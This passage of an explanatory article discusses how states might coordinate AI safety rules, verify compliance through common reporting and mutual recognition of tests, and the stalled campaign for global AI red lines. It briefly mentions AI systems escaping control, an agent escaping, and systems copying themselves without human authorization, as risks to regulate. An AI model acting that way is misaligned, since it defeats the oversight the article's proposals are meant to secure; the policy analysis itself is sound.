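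The last column shows the sea-wall problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. If nine states require safeguards and the tenth lets its developer publish an equally capable model without any, the attacker will use that model. The safeguards in the other nine states delay the attacker only if the tenth state's developer is behind theirs.

Loss of control over a superintelligence is harder to classify, which causes much of the disagreement about uniform limits. If careful developers could build a superintelligence safely, loss of control would resemble the escapes in the table, and each additional careful state would help. If nobody can build it safely, as Scher and colleagues believe, restraint by some countries only delays the disaster until another country builds it. The bottom row also matters, because a 10 percent annual risk may be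 tolerable for a break-in that engineers can repair, but not for something irreversible.

One lax state could also undo part of what the others achieved, even in preventing escapes. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns of a race to the bottom in which companies move to countries with weaker rules. Moving takes time because frontier training needs a large data center, but a four-month delay offers little protection.

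As a remedy, Macron suggested in a video message to a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November that countries make acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, which first listed six states. But the principles are so general that a careless company could accept them and keep its access.

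### Can anyone check compliance if every state uses its own method?

Compliance is easiest to check when a rule limits something outsiders can count. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors could check a cap on computation regardless of whether a state enforced it through licenses or criminal law.

A duty to test is much harder to check. After a year, the licensing state might report that it granted four licenses. The state with the old product law might report that nobody sued, while the third state might forward its companies' own reports. All three reports could be true, but nobody could compare them.

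A common reporting format would fix part of this. States would keep their own methods but answer the same questions about every model above an agreed size:

- How much computation did the developer use to train it?
- Which dangerous capabilities did someone test for, and who did the testing?
- How long did the testers have, and could they examine the model with its safeguards removed?
- What did they find, and what did the developer do about it?
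- Which serious incidents have happened since?

The Paris climate agreement has a somewhat similar system, with common tables for reporting emissions. The state that relies on product law would have to write "none" in the box for tests, which would be more informative than its ratification. But a form can't show whether a test was any good, and a government can fill it in falsely, so someone would need the right to compare a sample of answers with the original records.

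**Mutual recognition** goes further, because one state accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test. This saves companies time and lets small countries rely on evaluators they couldn't hire themselves. Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed shared test guidelines and good laboratory practice. American and European drug regulators rely on each other's factory inspections, but only after checking that the other side's inspectors were competent. The American agency took until 2019 to finish assessing the EU's national inspectorates.

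The chemical system would require states to give up some of their freedom to choose the means, and the shared guidelines could soon be out of date for AI. Assessing the testers looks more promising. Governments could give every testing institute a copy of the same model, which has been deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability, and see which institutes find that ability.

Two institutes could each report finding nothing dangerous in a model, but the remaining risk would depend on how many dangerous models their tests catch. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and neither institute raises false alarms. If one institute catches 90 percent of the dangerous models, a model it clears has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous (0.01/0.91). If the other catches only 40 percent, the chance is about 6 percent (0.06/0.96).

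Outsiders can verify that states with different methods ran the tests they promised, but they can't tell whether those states achieved similar safety unless someone has compared the tests. Even then, the US and China would be unlikely to trust each other's reports, so Scher and colleagues let both gather their own evidence.

Governments have endorsed the general idea of common evaluation methods. The signatories of the Paris Call want common technical standards, evaluation tools and methods to support their shared framework, according to the Élysée text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But no two governments appear to have agreed yet to accept each other's frontier tests in place of their own.

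### Enforce the laws that already exist

AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that criticized the Council of Europe's compromise on private companies, thinks seeking a global agreement is a mistake. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, responded to September's Call for Control by arguing that society is losing control of the companies, not the technology. In his view, a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on undisturbed meanwhile.

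Spielkamp wants the EU and the US to enforce European legislation and existing laws against hacking, and to make developers liable, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. If executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions, he said, the irresponsible behavior would soon end.

He is right about the timing. The European Commission can already fine providers of general-purpose models, and the maximum fine for the largest companies runs to billions.

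Hacking laws are less promising. The Budapest Convention requires states to criminalize unauthorized access only when it is intentional, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company meant its agent to escape. Liability for negligence would fit better, but it usually arises after someone has been harmed. Neither would help much if a disaster left no one to hold responsible. European law also does little to regulate a model that a company trains elsewhere and never offers in Europe.

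Governments can both enforce rules and negotiate agreements, though they have too few officials who understand frontier models to assign them to everything. Enforcement would also help the negotiators, because other states would see which rules work when a fine survives a court challenge.

### Would global rules slow useful development?

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown. The US government resists global rules partly because it, too, is concerned about holding the industry back.

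Delay can also harm people, because a rule that holds back a model for three months holds back any benefits to patients or researchers. Poor countries could lose the most, since Guterres himself says that AI "could compress decades of development into years". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than "the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the global South. A mistaken rule could do more harm if it applied worldwide, because no country would be free to try something else.

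Regulation and innovation can conflict, though the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) calls this a false conflict. It argues that the real obstacle is a patchwork of national rules and that common standards would give companies clear conditions. But it also accepts that overregulation stifles innovation, and both Finke and Scher et al. concede that the limits they propose would sacrifice economic benefits.

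Whether safety rules slow development depends on the rule. Mutual recognition could speed it up, because a company would test once instead of ten times. A cap on training is meant to slow it down. The objection that safety rules slow development is therefore strong against the superintelligence draft but very weak against anything governments have signed. Olson made this point in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* about the February 2025 summit statement, which the US refused to sign even though its 799 words were mostly hazy goals.

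### The red lines due by the end of 2026

Many critics think the texts are far too weak. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Olson that ambiguous pledges like those in the 2025 statement were a step backwards. He wanted governments to turn the companies' earlier promises into a requirement to test before release and share the results.

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA made a similar complaint in November 2026, that the Paris Call lacks teeth. CeSIA campaigns for shared limits on risk, which the Call doesn't set, so it was unlikely to be satisfied. Its criticism is still accurate, because a company can install a shutdown switch without agreeing when to use it. In the Call's defense, a rule about when to stop would be useless if companies couldn't stop.

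CeSIA and another nonprofit, The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

A red line is a prohibition that applies in all circumstances. The campaigners' examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and deploying systems that can copy themselves without human authorization. Red lines are stricter than the existing texts, but states could still choose how to enforce them. The campaigners imagine a treaty that contains the prohibitions, national governments that write them into law and license developers, and an international body that verifies the results.

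The organizers' plan was more modest than their demand. They hoped that governments would endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and define them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. A General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing states would follow by December, and treaty negotiations would come after that.

The plan went wrong at the first step. CeSIA titled its newsletter on the New Delhi declaration *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), a reference to the declaration's seven themes. As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on red lines, and no resolution or joint statement appears to have started negotiations.

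At six campaign workshops across five countries, participants kept naming the same six subjects, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, but agreeing on numbers is harder. According to a fundraising page for the campaign on Manifund, OpenAI and Anthropic set one of their thresholds at different points, a fivefold acceleration for OpenAI and a twofold one for Anthropic. If two American companies with similar products choose different thresholds, 190 governments will not easily agree on one.

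The closest thing to an official response came at the Barbados summit, where Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He urged them to develop it within a year and to add independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to begin the discussions.
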